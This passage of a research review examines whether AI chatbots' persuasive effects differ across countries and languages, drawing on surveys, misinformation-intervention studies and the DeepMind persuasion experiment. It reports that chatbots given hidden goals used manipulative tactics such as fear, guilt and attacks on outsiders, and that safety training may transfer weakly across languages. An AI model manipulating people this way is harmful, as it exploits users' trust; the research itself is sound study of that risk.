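The cultural explanation for Japan is also too flexible, because it can fit either outcome. The researchers first suggest that Japanese traditions of attributing spirit to objects could make people more open to seeing AI as human. After the negative result, they suggest that familiarity with human-like machines has made Japanese users quicker to notice a poor imitation. Either could be true, but testing them requires a new experiment with a prediction made in advance.

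Most importantly here, the chatbot didn't try to persuade anyone. Someone may entrust points to a friendly chatbot and still reject its view on taxes, and the label experiment shows that persuasion can stay much the same when one kind of trust falls. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues list persuasion and fraud among the settings that future experiments should test.

### The language of the conversation

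Language can affect persuasion because the model may produce different arguments in Hindi than in English, or because Hindi speakers may respond differently to the same arguments. An experiment that compares a Hindi chat in Delhi with an English chat in London can't separate these effects.

*Analysing Differences in Persuasive Language in LLM-Generated Text* (Pauli, Barrett and colleagues, 2026) varied only the language in which the AI had to reply. GPT-5-mini received the same requests in English, such as to write a message persuading a co-worker to swap shifts, and replied in 16 languages. GPT-4o compared the replies on 19 features of persuasive language and rated the Japanese ones as significantly more formal and polite than the English ones. Persuasive style can therefore differ between languages before any human reads the text.

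In all the languages tested, messages to women were warmer and more emotional, and messages to men were more direct. The size of this difference varied by language, but it didn't correlate with gender inequality in the countries where each language is spoken. That counts against the simple idea that a model absorbs a country's customs along with its language. However, the study covers only one model, and its categories of persuasion come mostly from Western theories. The automatic judge was also less consistent in some languages, including Vietnamese. No participants read the messages, so the results don't show whether more polite messages are more persuasive to Japanese readers.

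*Mind the Gap!* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2025) varied both the output and the audience. Writers produced English and Spanish advertisements for the World Wildlife Fund, some with help from a small Llama 3.1 model that performed worse in Spanish. Other participants then read an advertisement and divided £1.50 between themselves and the charity. Donations were very stable across conditions, although there was moderate evidence that advertisements written by people without AI help raised less. Given this stability, the task is probably too insensitive to reveal much about language.

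Readers' beliefs about the author seemed to matter more. Spanish-speaking women who thought an AI had written the advertisement gave substantially less, and more of them gave nothing. Other groups showed differences in the same direction, but these were small and not significant. This is at best suggestive evidence of a cultural difference. The researchers did not randomise readers' beliefs, and readers were poor at telling AI text from human text, so a woman's dislike of the advertisement may have led her both to give little and to guess that an AI had written it.

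### Why a model may argue differently in Hindi, Polish and English

The most obvious reason is that models are trained on more text in some languages than in others. Biswas and colleagues report that English made up about 79% of the training text of PaLM 2, an older Google model, and Spanish 2%. Hindi has hundreds of millions of speakers but comparatively little text online. A model trained on less text in a language may have fewer local examples to draw on and write less naturally. The gap can be small for large models and widely written languages. For example, GPT-4 scored 85.5% on a broad knowledge test in English and 84% in Spanish.

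The chatbots in the Canadian and Polish election experiments lost much of their effect when they couldn't use facts, so a model that can recall fewer relevant facts in Hindi may be less persuasive in that language. But using Polish doesn't seem to have weakened the chatbots much. The Polish conversations produced about the same gap in candidate preference as the Canadian ones, though something else about Poland may have made up for a weaker performance.

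In some languages, a chatbot also has to choose how formally to address people. English has one ordinary word for "you", while Hindi has three levels of politeness and Polish separates the familiar *ty* from the formal *pan* and *pani*. The wrong choice may sound rude or stiff. Models also process text in fragments called tokens, and some languages need more tokens than English to express the same thing. If researchers cap the length of replies in tokens, the chatbot may have room for fewer arguments in Hindi than in English.

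Safety training may also carry over imperfectly from one language to another. Biswas and colleagues cite research that found more safety problems in languages with little training data. A model that refuses to invent a deadline in English might therefore invent one in another language. This would be a difference in propensity, and it could raise or lower efficacy depending on whether the tactic works.

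A better experiment would separate the effect of the model's output from the effect of the audience's response to the language. Researchers could randomly assign people fluent in both Hindi and English to read an argument the model wrote in English, a faithful Hindi translation of it, or an argument the model wrote directly in Hindi. If the translation worked as well as the English original but the directly written Hindi argument did worse, the cause would be the model's Hindi output. If both Hindi versions did worse, readers' response to the language would be the more likely cause.

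Each participant should see only one language, because a poor experience with an AI in one language can affect how people use it in another. Biswas and colleagues found that bilingual writers who first used the weaker Spanish assistant relied less on the English one afterwards. Even with this design, the results would apply only to bilingual Indians, who are probably richer and better educated than Hindi speakers in general.

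### Messages tailored to a culture

An AI can also deliberately adapt its message to a culture, as advertisers have. *From We to Me* (2026) presents a method for shifting a narrative between a collectivist framing, which stresses relationships and group belonging, and an individualist one, which stresses autonomy and personal achievement. The method changes the text, but an experiment with both audiences would be needed to show whether the collectivist version persuades more people in India than in the United States. Adapting the message may not make it more persuasive, since removing personal tailoring had no clear effect in the Polish election experiment. But tailoring to one voter's stated concerns may work differently from tailoring to a whole culture.

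*AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email* (2026) describes a design that could answer such a question, although it concerns how people write, not what they believe. Japanese and American participants write professional emails, either without AI or starting from an AI draft in one of two styles. A "high-context" draft leaves much for the reader to infer, as the researchers expect Japanese emails to do, and a "low-context" draft states things explicitly. The design deliberately varies both the output and the audience, using both styles with each nationality.

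Before collecting data, the researchers predicted that people would keep more of a draft that matched their own culture, and that a mismatched draft would shift their style more. Both predictions are interactions between the draft's style and the person's country. A study of persuasion would replace the drafts with arguments about a policy and measure the change in opinion.

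## Proposed explanations: trust in AI, culture and styles of answering

The DeepMind study covered three subjects, public policy, finance and health, with 10,101 participants in all. One group talked to an AI that had a hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative tactics, a second group talked to an AI that had only the hidden goal, and a control group talked to neither. When the subject was public policy or health, participants in India were more likely than those in Britain or the United States to agree to sign a petition or consult a health adviser, and to give up part of a bonus to make a donation or try a supplement. But they were less likely to strengthen the view they started with. Akbulut and colleagues counted a view as strengthened if the person's rating moved at least half the remaining distance to its end of the 0–100 scale, for example from 60 to 80. Judging by their p-values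 and sample sizes, the gaps between India and the other two countries on these outcomes are very roughly 5 to 20 percentage points.

The usual explanations are that people in India trust AI more, hold different cultural values, or answer questions differently. Greater trust in AI should mainly affect people who talked to it, whereas a habit of agreeing to requests should also produce more signatures in the control group, which read one-sided cards instead of talking to the AI. The published comparisons can't separate these explanations, because Akbulut and colleagues combined the control group with the two AI groups when they compared countries. The Indian pattern is therefore a difference in outcome rates that may have nothing to do with the AI.

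### Trust in AI and familiarity with it

People who believe that AI is accurate have less reason to check its claims or think of objections. The effect of familiarity is harder to predict, because frequent users may be in the habit of accepting a chatbot's answers or may have seen enough mistakes to doubt them.

*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 48,340 people online in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. It measured trust with seven questions about how willing people were to rely on an AI system's output or share information with the system.

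| | India | Britain | United States | Canada | Poland |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in AI (1 to 7) | 5.2 | 3.9 | 3.8 | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| Self-rated ability to use AI (1 to 7) | 5.5 | 4.2 | 4.4 | 4.1 | 4.5 |
| Use AI at least every few months | 92% | 52% | 53% | 50% | 69% |
| Have had some AI training | 64% | 27% | 28% | 24% | 29% |
| Have a university degree | 87% | 50% | 56% | 47% | 45% |

Indian respondents reported far more trust in AI and far more experience with it than British or American ones. CRN India's *India leads the AI trust revolution* reports that 76% of the Indian respondents trusted AI, compared with 46% across all the countries surveyed.

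Trust in AI doesn't always rise with familiarity. In the survey, people who used AI more also trusted it more (a correlation of 0.48). But between 2022 and 2024, the share of American employees using AI at work rose from 37% to 66%, while Americans' willingness to rely on AI fell from 4.2 to 3.9 out of 7. In Britain, use at work rose from 37% to 60% and willingness to rely on AI fell from 4.1 to 3.7. Wider use of AI in a country could therefore make its people either easier or harder for AI to persuade.

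The last row of the table suggests that these Indian respondents may not have been typical of the country. Pew Research Center interviewed a nationally representative sample in India face to face for *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) and got very different results. Only 14% of Indians had heard a lot about AI, according to BOOM's *India Ranks Lowest in Global Awareness of AI, Pew Survey Finds*, compared with about half of adults in wealthier countries such as the United States. Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025) reports that 19% of Indians were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with half of Americans.

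The differences between countries that Gillespie and colleagues found remained after they controlled for age and education, but those controls can't account for the views of people who never join an online panel. Pew's survey is therefore probably more representative of India as a whole. The DeepMind team also recruited its participants online, through crowd-working platforms, so the online survey is probably the better guide to the people in that experiment.

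Indian participants agreed to act more often but did not change their beliefs more. If trust had made them easier to persuade, both should have increased. On policy questions, India and Britain also did not differ significantly in how often people switched sides (p = 0.64), although their average trust scores in the online survey are 1.3 points apart.

Average trust in AI explains the results of the election experiments even less well. It is almost the same in the United States, Canada and Poland, yet the chatbots had a much larger effect in Canada and Poland. General trust in AI may be a poor measure of trust in a chatbot that talks about politics, though.

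National averages can also hide a relationship between how much individuals trust AI and how much it persuades them, though the evidence for one is mixed. In the puzzle experiments by Vodrahalli and colleagues, people's belief in the adviser predicted whether they took its advice. But the Chinese label that Liu and colleagues tested lowered one kind of trust without detectably reducing persuasion.

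The DeepMind participants' ratings of the chatbot only partly fit the trust explanation. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated its knowledge at about 4.3 in policy conversations and between 4.1 and 4.2 in financial ones. Relative to the cards, however, the chatbot multiplied the odds of a strengthened belief by about 1.4 on policy and by 3.5 to 4.8 on finance. If the ratings determined persuasion, the effect on policy should have been at least as large, though this is not a clean test because the financial cards may have been weaker. In health, the chatbot got its lowest ratings and had its weakest effects, as the trust explanation would predict.

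### Cultural values

Cross-cultural psychologists often rank countries from individualist, where people mainly look after themselves and their close family, to collectivist, where loyalty to a larger group matters more. Hofstede, Hofstede and Minkov's *Cultures and Organizations* (2010) gives the United States 91 for individualism, Britain 89, Canada 80, Poland 60 and India 48. People in collectivist countries might give more weight to what others think and so be easier for a chatbot to sway.

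There is good evidence that conformity differs between countries. *Culture and Conformity* (Bond and Smith, 1996) pooled 133 experiments from 17 countries that used a test devised by the psychologist Solomon Asch. In the test, a participant judges which of several lines matches another in length, after a group of actors has unanimously given a wrong answer. People in collectivist countries went along with the actors more often. Smith and Bond's textbook *Social Psychology Across Cultures* (1998) gives the rate of wrong answers as about 25% in individualist countries and 37% in collectivist ones. Conformity in the United States had also fallen since the 1950s, so a country's level can change.

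However, a person talking to a chatbot isn't facing a group, although the chatbot can claim that most people agree with it. The DeepMind team looked for this kind of pressure as one of eight manipulative tactics, but the model most often used appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and attacks on outsiders. In the health experiment, the control group may have felt more influence from other people than the group that talked to the AI, because its cards showed what appeared to be reviews by members of a focus group. If Indian participants were especially responsive to other people's opinions, the cards should have influenced them more, and the AI's advantage over the cards should have been smaller in India.

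In *Compliance with a Request in Two Cultures* (1999), Cialdini, Wosinska and colleagues asked American and Polish students whether they would take part in an unpaid marketing survey. Some students first considered how often they themselves had agreed to such requests, and others considered how often their peers had. Both kinds of information affected both nationalities, but students' own history mattered more to the Americans and their peers' history mattered more to the Poles.

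This result fits the DeepMind pattern badly. Participants gave their final rating of a policy and then saw a petition that always matched that rating, so anyone who wanted to act consistently would have been inclined to sign. If Indians resemble Poles in this respect, that inclination should have been weaker in India than in the United States, yet Indian participants signed more often. The comparison is weak, however, because Poland and India have little in common beyond a lower individualism score than the United States.

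Culture could also affect which arguments persuade people. An advertiser might stress family in a collectivist country and personal success in an individualist one. *Adapting Consumer Advertising Appeals to Cultural Values* (Hornikx and O'Keefe, 2009) pooled experiments on advertisements matched to a culture's values and found them only slightly more persuasive than unmatched ones, with a correlation of about 0.07. If half of all viewers chose the product, a correlation of that size would mean that about 54% chose it after a matched advertisement and 46% after an unmatched one.

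The DeepMind team localised its material. For instance, Indian participants discussed farm subsidies or gig work and chose between investment funds with Indian names. The model may still have argued in a way that suited Americans better, which could have reduced belief strengthening in India. But if cultural fit matters about as much for chatbots as for advertisements, a poor fit would explain only a small part of a 20-point gap, and it would not explain why Indian participants agreed to act more often.

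Individualism doesn't explain the election results well either. Canada and Poland are 20 points apart on the index, but the AI's effect on candidate preference was nearly identical in the two countries. With so few countries, however, almost any national characteristic can seem to fit or fail by chance. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues compared ten countries' cultural distance from the United States with how human-like people there found a chatbot. The correlation was 0.52, but with ten countries it would have to reach about 0.63 to be statistically significant.

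A national average is also a poor guide to the individuals in an experiment. Indian crowd workers, for example, may be considerably less collectivist than India's national score suggests. And if people in one country are on average half a standard deviation more collectivist than people in another, a randomly chosen person from the first will be more collectivist than a randomly chosen person from the second only about 64% of the time. Cialdini and colleagues also measured the students' personal individualism, and found that it accounted for most of the difference between the Americans and the Poles. Researchers who suspect that collectivism affects AI persuasion should therefore measure it in each participant.

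### Styles of answering

People with the same opinion can answer a survey question differently. Some tend to agree with any statement they are given, which survey researchers call acquiescence. Others favor the ends or the middle of a scale. These response styles vary between countries, so they can make opinions appear to differ between countries when they don't.

*The Relation Between Culture and Response Styles* (Johnson, Kulesa and colleagues, 2005) examined surveys from 19 countries and found more extreme answers in those with high "power distance", where people are readier to accept unequal power. Acquiescence was less common in individualist countries and in those with high power distance. India has low individualism and high power distance on Hofstede's indices, so these findings predict more extreme answers there. They give no clear prediction about acquiescence, because India's low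 individualism would suggest more of it and its high power distance less.

Ipsos (2026) found that nearly 80% of affluent online consumers in India were excited about AI and 63% were anxious about it. Ipsos' *The British reserve*, which draws on the same 32-country survey, reports that 29% of Britons were excited and 62% were nervous. The Indian respondents may feel more excited than Britons and just as worried. But they may also be more willing to agree with both statements, in which case they are less anxious than Britons and their excitement is less unusual than it appears.

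The survey by Gillespie and colleagues gives some evidence against a strong habit of agreeing among Indian respondents. They rated AI's benefits at 4.0 out of 5, against 3.1 in Britain and the United States, but respondents in all three countries rated its risks at 3.4. A general habit of agreeing should have raised both ratings, unless Indians see fewer risks and the habit happened to raise their risk rating to the same level as the others.

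The same survey tested whether people know that social media, virtual assistants and facial recognition use AI. On average, 23% of Indians did not know this, compared with 35% of Britons and 33% of Americans. The test doesn't rely on people rating their own knowledge, but the correct answer was "yes" all three times, so a person who said yes to everything would have got full marks. A question about a technology that doesn't use AI would have helped identify people who answered this way.

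Rating scales can also introduce ideas that people hadn't considered. In the ten-country chatbot study by Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 75% of participants rated the chatbot as at least somewhat conscious, but fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness when asked what had made it seem human or not. Many had apparently given a high rating to a quality they had barely thought about.

#### How a style can look like persuasion

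A habit of giving higher ratings cancels out when researchers compare the AI group with the control group. Extreme answering exaggerates the difference between the groups. If people place every rating twice as far from the midpoint as their real opinion, a real effect of five points looks like ten, at least until ratings reach the end of the scale.

The rule for strengthened beliefs complicates this further. In the invented examples below, a person with a moderate answering style reports their opinion exactly, while a person with an extreme style reports a number twice as far from 50, up to a maximum of 100.

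| Real change in opinion | Moderate answerer reports | Extreme answerer reports |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 70 | 60 to 70 (not strengthened) | 70 to 90 (strengthened) |
| 75 to 90 | 75 to 90 (strengthened) | 100 to 100 (not strengthened) |

The same change in opinion can therefore count as strengthening in one case but not in another, and a tendency to choose extreme answers can make a country's rate too high or too low.

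The DeepMind team's other belief measure is less affected by how people use the scale. It records whether a person crossed the midpoint to the side the AI or the cards argued for, and stretching a rating away from 50 never moves anyone across 50. If Indian participants mainly used the scale differently, they should differ from the others less in switching sides than in strengthening, and they did. On policy, the India–Britain difference was clear for strengthening (p = 0.0001) but not for switching. On health, the evidence for a difference was overwhelming for strengthening and modest for switching (p = 0.018), although the two measures had fairly similar sample sizes. This suggests that part of the belief gap comes from how people use the scale, but it isn't conclusive. Only people who initially disagreed with the message could switch, and they may respond differently from people who agreed.

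Acquiescence is a good explanation for the extra signatures in India, because a person who finds it rude to refuse a request may sign a petition even if a chatbot hasn't changed their mind. It is a weaker explanation for the donations and supplement trials, because those cost participants part of their bonus, and the value of that bonus also differed between countries.

#### Checking whether answers are comparable

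One remedy is the anchoring vignette, a short description of an imaginary person that participants in every country rate on the same scale as themselves. *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research* (King, Murray and colleagues, 2004) used vignettes to compare how much say people in China and Mexico felt they had in government. Chinese respondents rated their own influence higher than Mexican respondents did, but they also gave higher ratings to imaginary people with little influence. Adjusting for this reversed the order of the two countries.

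Participants in an experiment on AI persuasion could read about "Asha", who thinks a minimum wage would help workers but worries about job losses, and rate how strongly she supports it. If Indians rated her support at 80 and Britons at 65, researchers could adjust participants' ratings of their own views for this difference. This works only if people in both countries understand the description in the same way and judge Asha by the standards they apply to themselves.

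When researchers measure an attitude with several questions, they can also test for measurement invariance, which means that the questions relate to the attitude in the same way in each country. The usual model for each question is:

answer = intercept + loading × attitude + error

The loading is how much the answer rises when the attitude rises by one unit, and the intercept is the answer expected from someone whose attitude is zero. If the loadings are equal across countries, researchers can compare changes in the attitude, including treatment effects. To compare averages, they also need equal intercepts. For example, if Indians answered every trust question half a point higher than equally trusting Britons, the true gap in trust would be 0.8 points rather than 1.3.

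Gillespie and colleagues had professionals translate the survey and others translate it back, removed people who failed attention checks, and confirmed that answers to related questions were consistent. But this consistency doesn't show that the intercepts are equal. A habit of agreeing can even increase it, because someone who says yes to everything gives consistent answers to questions worded in the same direction.

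This test requires several questions, so it doesn't apply to the DeepMind study, which measured belief with a single 0–100 rating. Future studies could use vignettes or ask about each policy in several ways, including some where agreeing means opposing the policy.

### What the DeepMind data could still show

Akbulut and colleagues collected some of the information needed to test these explanations. After the final task, they asked participants how well they understood and used AI and whether they thought it was good for themselves and humanity. But their 24 chi-squared tests, which check whether outcome rates differ between groups, compare outcomes only by experimental condition or by country, so none examines whether these answers explain why the countries differed.

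The simplest next step would be to compare signing rates among the card readers alone, because a habit of agreeing would affect their rates but trust in AI should make little difference.

Researchers could then test trust directly by adding it to the regression for a difference between countries:

outcome = a + b × AI + c × country + d × (AI × country) + e × trust + f × (AI × trust)

Here f measures whether the AI has a larger effect on people who trust it more. If trust explains why the AI works better in one country, f should be positive and adding the trust terms to the model should move d towards zero. A positive e would mean only that people who trust AI more are more likely to sign, with or without a chatbot. The same approach would work for AI literacy, or for collectivism in a future study that measured it.

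Participants answered these questions after the conversation, which is a problem for this analysis. A persuasive chatbot may have improved their opinion of AI, and a repetitive one may have lowered it. If so, the answers are partly a result of the treatment, and adjusting for them can bias the estimate. Asking the questions before the conversation would avoid this, ideally a few days before so that they don't put participants on their guard.

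Response styles could affect the attitude answers too. If some people tend to agree both with positive statements about AI and to requests to sign petitions, trust will appear to predict signing even when it has no influence. The questionnaire allows a partial check because some of its statements are negative, such as that AI is a threat to humans or that new AI applications are hard to learn. Someone who agrees with these and also with the statements that AI is good for humanity and easy to use probably tends to agree regardless of content. The team says it aims to release its data, which would let other researchers compare how common such answers are in India, Britain and the United States.

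## How persuasion without AI has carried over between countries

The DeepMind study and the election experiments each covered three countries, too few to show how much persuasion usually varies between countries. Experiments without AI have tested a wider range of audiences. In many of them, researchers give people advice, a game or a video meant to make them more sceptical of false news, then measure what they believe or would share. This is also persuasion, although it teaches people to doubt claims, while a political chatbot is meant to make them accept some.

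### The same advice in the United States and two parts of India

In 2017 Facebook showed users in 14 countries tips for spotting false news, such as being sceptical of shocking headlines. Guess, Lerner and colleagues (2020), in *A digital media literacy intervention increases discernment between mainstream and false news*, tested versions of these tips on three groups: an online panel matched to the US population, an online sample of Hindi speakers from across India, and a random sample of voters in four largely rural constituencies of Uttar Pradesh. Interviewers asked the questions aloud in these constituencies because many people there read poorly.

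Participants rated real headlines from 1 (not at all accurate) to 4 (very accurate), with or without seeing the tips first. "Discernment" is the average rating of mainstream headlines minus the average rating of false ones.

| | United States, online | India, online | Uttar Pradesh, face to face |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in the first survey | 4,907 | 3,273 | 3,744 |
| University graduates | 32% | 76% | 6% |
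| False headlines believed without the tips | 32% | 49% | about 62% |
| Effect of the tips on ratings of false headlines | −0.20 | −0.13 | about −0.01 |
| Effect of the tips on discernment | +0.15 | +0.06 | about +0.01 |

The rural effects in the table are the online Indian estimates plus the differences that Guess and colleagues report between the two Indian groups.

On false headlines, the two Indian groups differ by 0.12 points (95% interval 0.05 to 0.19), and the online Indians and the Americans differ by 0.07 (0.01 to 0.13). On discernment, the Indian groups differ by 0.06, which could be due to chance, and the online Indians and the Americans differ by 0.08. Differences within India can therefore be about as large as the difference between India and the United States. A team that had tested only one of the Indian groups would have reported either that the advice works in India, though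 less well than in America, or that it doesn't work there, depending on the group.

Part of the gap between the Americans and the online Indians may come from how many people took the advice in. When the researchers asked about the content of the tips, 66% of the Americans who had been shown them answered correctly, against 28% of the online Indians. If the tips did nothing for people who failed these questions, then:

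effect on people who took in the tips = effect on everyone shown them ÷ share who took them in

Dividing the effect on discernment by the share of people who understood the advice gives about 0.22 in both the United States (0.146 ÷ 0.66) and the online Indian sample (0.063 ÷ 0.28), so the gap disappears. This calculation assumes that the advice affected only people who understood it. That is doubtful, because someone can get a question about the advice wrong and still become more suspicious of headlines, which would inflate the Indian figure more than the American one. But it is quite plausible that a message works equally well on people who understand it, and that countries differ mainly in how many people understand it. General education doesn't explain the difference in understanding, since the online Indian sample included more than twice as many graduates as the American one. Guess and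 colleagues suggest that the advice was less familiar or harder to follow in India.

The rural group differed from the online Indians in too many ways to identify one cause. Only 11% used the messaging app WhatsApp, compared with 90% of the online group, so most had little practice at judging news on a screen. Rural participants also heard the headlines from an interviewer instead of reading them. The tips had similar effects on WhatsApp users in both groups, which suggests that experience with online news may explain the difference, but the rural sample included only about 400 WhatsApp users and the estimate for them is very imprecise.

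### Games and videos in India

Psychological inoculation shows people a weakened form of a manipulative technique so that they recognise the real thing later. Games based on this idea had repeatedly worked in Western samples. *Gamified Inoculation Against Misinformation in India* (Harjani, Basol and colleagues, 2023) tested one on 757 people in north India and found no significant effect on how reliable they thought misleading messages were, how confident they were in that judgement, or how willing they were to share the messages.

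Panizza, Camminga and colleagues (2025) discuss possible reasons for this result in *Adopt a cultural-historical perspective to adapt misinformation interventions*. The researchers who tested the game went door to door and handed people smartphones or tablets in an area where an estimated 25% of households are digitally literate, so some participants may have struggled with the device. However, the results were much the same among those who managed to enter the game's password, a rough sign of digital skill.

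The sample was also too small to rule out a modest benefit. Guess and colleagues estimated that their tips on false headlines had an effect of 0.20 standard deviations in the United States and 0.11 in an online Indian sample. If half of the 757 people played the game, a simple comparison of the two groups would detect an effect of 0.20 nearly 80% of the time, but would detect an effect of 0.11 only about a third of the time. The result is therefore decent evidence that the game's effect on these people was smaller than 0.20, but weak evidence that it had no effect at all.

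The evidence that such games work elsewhere is also less certain than it looks. Iyengar, Gupta and Priya (2023), in *Inoculation against conspiracy theories*, found that Indian participants became better at detecting misinformation after playing *Bad News*, a game in which the player acts as a misinformation tycoon. But Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2025), in *Re-examining the bad news game*, found no evidence that the game helps people tell true Indian headlines from fake ones. A game that makes players distrust everything will seem to work if researchers look only at false headlines. If some of the Western successes came about this way, a failure in India need not reflect a difference between countries.

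Some disappointing results come from people who were already online, so poor digital skills can't explain all of them. In an American test on YouTube, short videos about manipulation techniques raised viewers' ability to recognise the techniques by 5% on average, the University of Cambridge reported. The test covered users over 18, according to Nieman Lab's *Can you inoculate people against misinformation before they even see it?* (2022). *Countering Misinformation in India through Prebunking* describes several studies of five humorous videos made for India with a well-known influencer. The studies, the largest of which had 129,710 people on YouTube, found some significant improvements but no consistent one. The videos and most of the techniques differed between the two countries, so this isn't a clean comparison of Indians with Americans.

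Panizza and colleagues read the research as showing that interventions designed for the internet are less likely to work the more an audience differs from the usual online sample. They cite an inoculation experiment that did work in Uttar Pradesh, the state where Guess and colleagues found no effect. That experiment's researchers recruited people through Facebook advertisements, and 83% of the participants were graduates, compared with about 5% of the region's population.

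More intensive interventions aren't always more effective. In *Educative Interventions to Combat Misinformation*, Badrinathan gave Indians an hour of in-person media-literacy training before the 2019 election, and Panizza and colleagues count this experiment among those that found no effect. They also describe a mock radio news report that reduced support for vigilantism in India and Pakistan. The report was realistic and its format familiar, and its success suggests that these audiences are not generally hard to persuade. An AI might likewise have little effect through typed chat and a larger one by voice, but the radio experiment did not test this.

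### Accuracy prompts in 16 countries

Arechar, Allen and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and combatting misinformation across 16 countries on six continents*, ran the same experiment on 34,286 social media users, including people in the United States, Britain and India. Each participant saw ten true and ten false headlines about COVID-19. The topic mattered everywhere, so using it avoided the usual problem of finding one that is comparable across countries.

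Belief in the false headlines varied greatly between countries, and participants in India believed them more than twice as much as those in Britain. Belief in true headlines varied little. These figures measure how much people believed the headlines, so they don't show that a persuasive message would change beliefs more in India than in Britain.

The researchers measured treatment effects separately. Some participants only said how likely they would be to share each headline. Others first received either an accuracy prompt, which asked them to judge whether one unrelated headline was accurate, or four short tips taken from Facebook's advice. The outcome was sharing discernment, or how much more willing people were to share true headlines than false ones.

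| | Accuracy prompt | Tips |
|---|---|---|
| Average effect on sharing discernment (95% interval) | 0.171 (0.098 to 0.244) | 0.076 (0.041 to 0.110) |
| Share of variation between countries beyond sampling error (95% interval) | 74% (32% to 87%) | 0% (0% to 44%) |

Both measures helped on average, but the effect of the prompt clearly differed between countries. Assuming the estimates for each country were about equally precise, the published figures imply that the true effects had a standard deviation of roughly 0.13 around the average of 0.17. If the true effects followed a bell curve, they would fall between 0.04 and 0.30 in about two thirds of countries, and the prompt would have no benefit or do slight harm in roughly one in ten.

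The effect of the tips looks more uniform across countries, and Arechar and colleagues found no significant variation in it, but the experiment could easily have missed some. By the same calculation, each country's estimate had a standard error of about 0.07, nearly as large as the average effect. The interval in the table allows a standard deviation across countries of up to about 0.06, in which case the tips would be almost twice as effective as average in some countries and nearly useless in others.

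Arechar and colleagues have a good explanation for why the prompt's effect varied. The prompt is meant to remind people to care about accuracy, so it should help most where people can recognise false headlines but share them anyway. Across countries, the size of this gap correlated at 0.76 with the prompt's effect. Some of the correlation is automatic, because the researchers calculated both quantities by subtracting the same group's sharing discernment, so any random error in it pushes both in the same direction. This error probably isn't the main reason for the correlation, since sampling error accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in the prompt's effect.

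The samples limit how far these results extend, because participants had to use social media and, in some countries, were more educated than the general population. The Indian participants were therefore probably closer to the online sample in the experiment by Guess and colleagues than to the villagers of Uttar Pradesh. The two studies are compatible, because advice can help internet users in many countries and still do nothing for people who rarely see news online.

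### Advertisements in one American election

The strongest evidence that persuasion varies little comes from political advertising. *The small effects of political advertising are small* (Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, 2020) reports 59 experiments that tested 49 advertisements from the 2016 presidential campaign on 34,000 Americans. Over 29 weeks, the researchers randomly assigned people to watch campaign advertisements or one for car insurance, then asked them about the candidates.

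On average, an advertisement moved opinion of its target by 0.05 points on a five-point scale, and the effects had a standard deviation of 0.07 points. The average effect on voting intentions was 0.7 percentage points, which was not clearly different from zero, and those effects had a standard deviation of 2 points. Attack advertisements worked about as well as positive ones, and Republicans, Democrats and independents responded about equally. Democrats, but not Republicans, responded more to advertisements for their own side.

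Party, state and month varied, but everyone in these experiments was American, watched television ads in the same style and was judging candidates in the same race under the same electoral system. The results therefore can't show how a Polish or Indian audience would differ.

On a scale from 0 to 100, the average effect in the advertising experiments would be about 1.2 points, close to the 1.5 points by which a single chatbot moved preferences in the 2024 American presidential race. The outcomes aren't identical, but the similar effects may mean that American presidential contests are hard to influence by any method. The advertising data don't support the idea that this is because voters already know the candidates. Advertisements had a somewhat larger estimated effect in the general election than in the primaries, when voters knew less, though the difference was not statistically significant.

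### Agreement in direction and in size

A message's effects in two countries agree in direction if it moves people the same way in both, and in size if it moves them about equally far. If a message shifts opinion by two points in one country and by ten points the same way in another, its effects agree only in direction. The difference is easy to miss when researchers say that a method "works" in many countries. Guess, quoted in an article by Schoenberger, says the measures Arechar and colleagues tested "can be effective cross-nationally", which is a claim about direction.

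There is fairly good evidence that, among people who are used to the internet, persuasion works in the same direction across countries. The tips improved discernment in both of Guess and colleagues' online samples, and on average in the 16 countries. Arechar and colleagues also cite experiments in which fact-checks reduced false beliefs in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and Britain. *I Don't Think That's True, Bro!* (Badrinathan and Chauchard, 2023), an online experiment with about 5,100 people in India, found that corrections from other users substantially reduced belief in misinformation. Results agree much less for rural and less educated audiences, where studies usually find no detectable effect rather than a reversed one.

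There is little evidence that effects are similar in size across countries. The tips improved discernment more than twice as much among Americans as among online Indians, and the effect of the accuracy prompt varied strongly between countries. The advertising effects were all small, so they differed little in absolute terms, but they varied widely relative to their size, with a standard deviation larger than their average.

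A safety team that finds a chatbot persuasive in Britain can therefore reasonably expect it to persuade internet users elsewhere too, though not necessarily by the same number of points. Predicting the size of the effect requires data on the characteristics that make it larger or smaller.

### What is different about a conversation with an AI

An advertisement or a list of tips is the same for everyone, but a chatbot responds to what each person writes, so people in two countries may receive quite different arguments even if researchers use the same model and instructions. This could make effects more equal. If someone in Uttar Pradesh doesn't understand a piece of advice, a chatbot can explain it again with a local example, which might narrow the gap that Guess and colleagues found. It could also make effects less equal, because people who type fluently and at length give the model more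 information to respond to, and the model may argue better in some languages than in others. Experiments without AI can't show which tendency is stronger.

AI conversations also tend to have larger effects than advertisements, so their effects can differ more between countries. If an advertisement moves opinion by 1.2 points in one country and half as much in another, the gap is 0.6 points, which hardly matters. If a conversation moves British opinion by about 10 points and opinion elsewhere by half as much, the gap is about 5 points.

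The accuracy prompt gives a rough idea of how much AI persuasion could vary between countries. The standard deviation of the prompt's effect across countries was about three quarters of its average effect. If AI persuasion varied in the same proportion around an average of 10 points, the standard deviation would be seven or eight points, and the six-point difference between the American and Canadian policy conversations would be ordinary. One intervention against misinformation is a weak basis for predicting how chatbots' effects vary, but it is a reason not to treat a six-point gap as evidence that either country is unusual.

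## Estimating an effect in a country that was not tested

Researchers can't run a persuasion experiment in every country where people use chatbots, so they usually have to estimate the effect in Brazil or Nigeria from results elsewhere, which statisticians call transporting the effect. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, work out when this is justified. They complain that researchers tend to list threats to generalisation, because this looks prudent, and rarely state the assumptions under which a result would carry over. The DeepMind team describes such a threat when it warns that results from one region may not generalise to others. The warning is reasonable, but it doesn't help anyone estimate the effect in a fourth country.

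### Four things that can change

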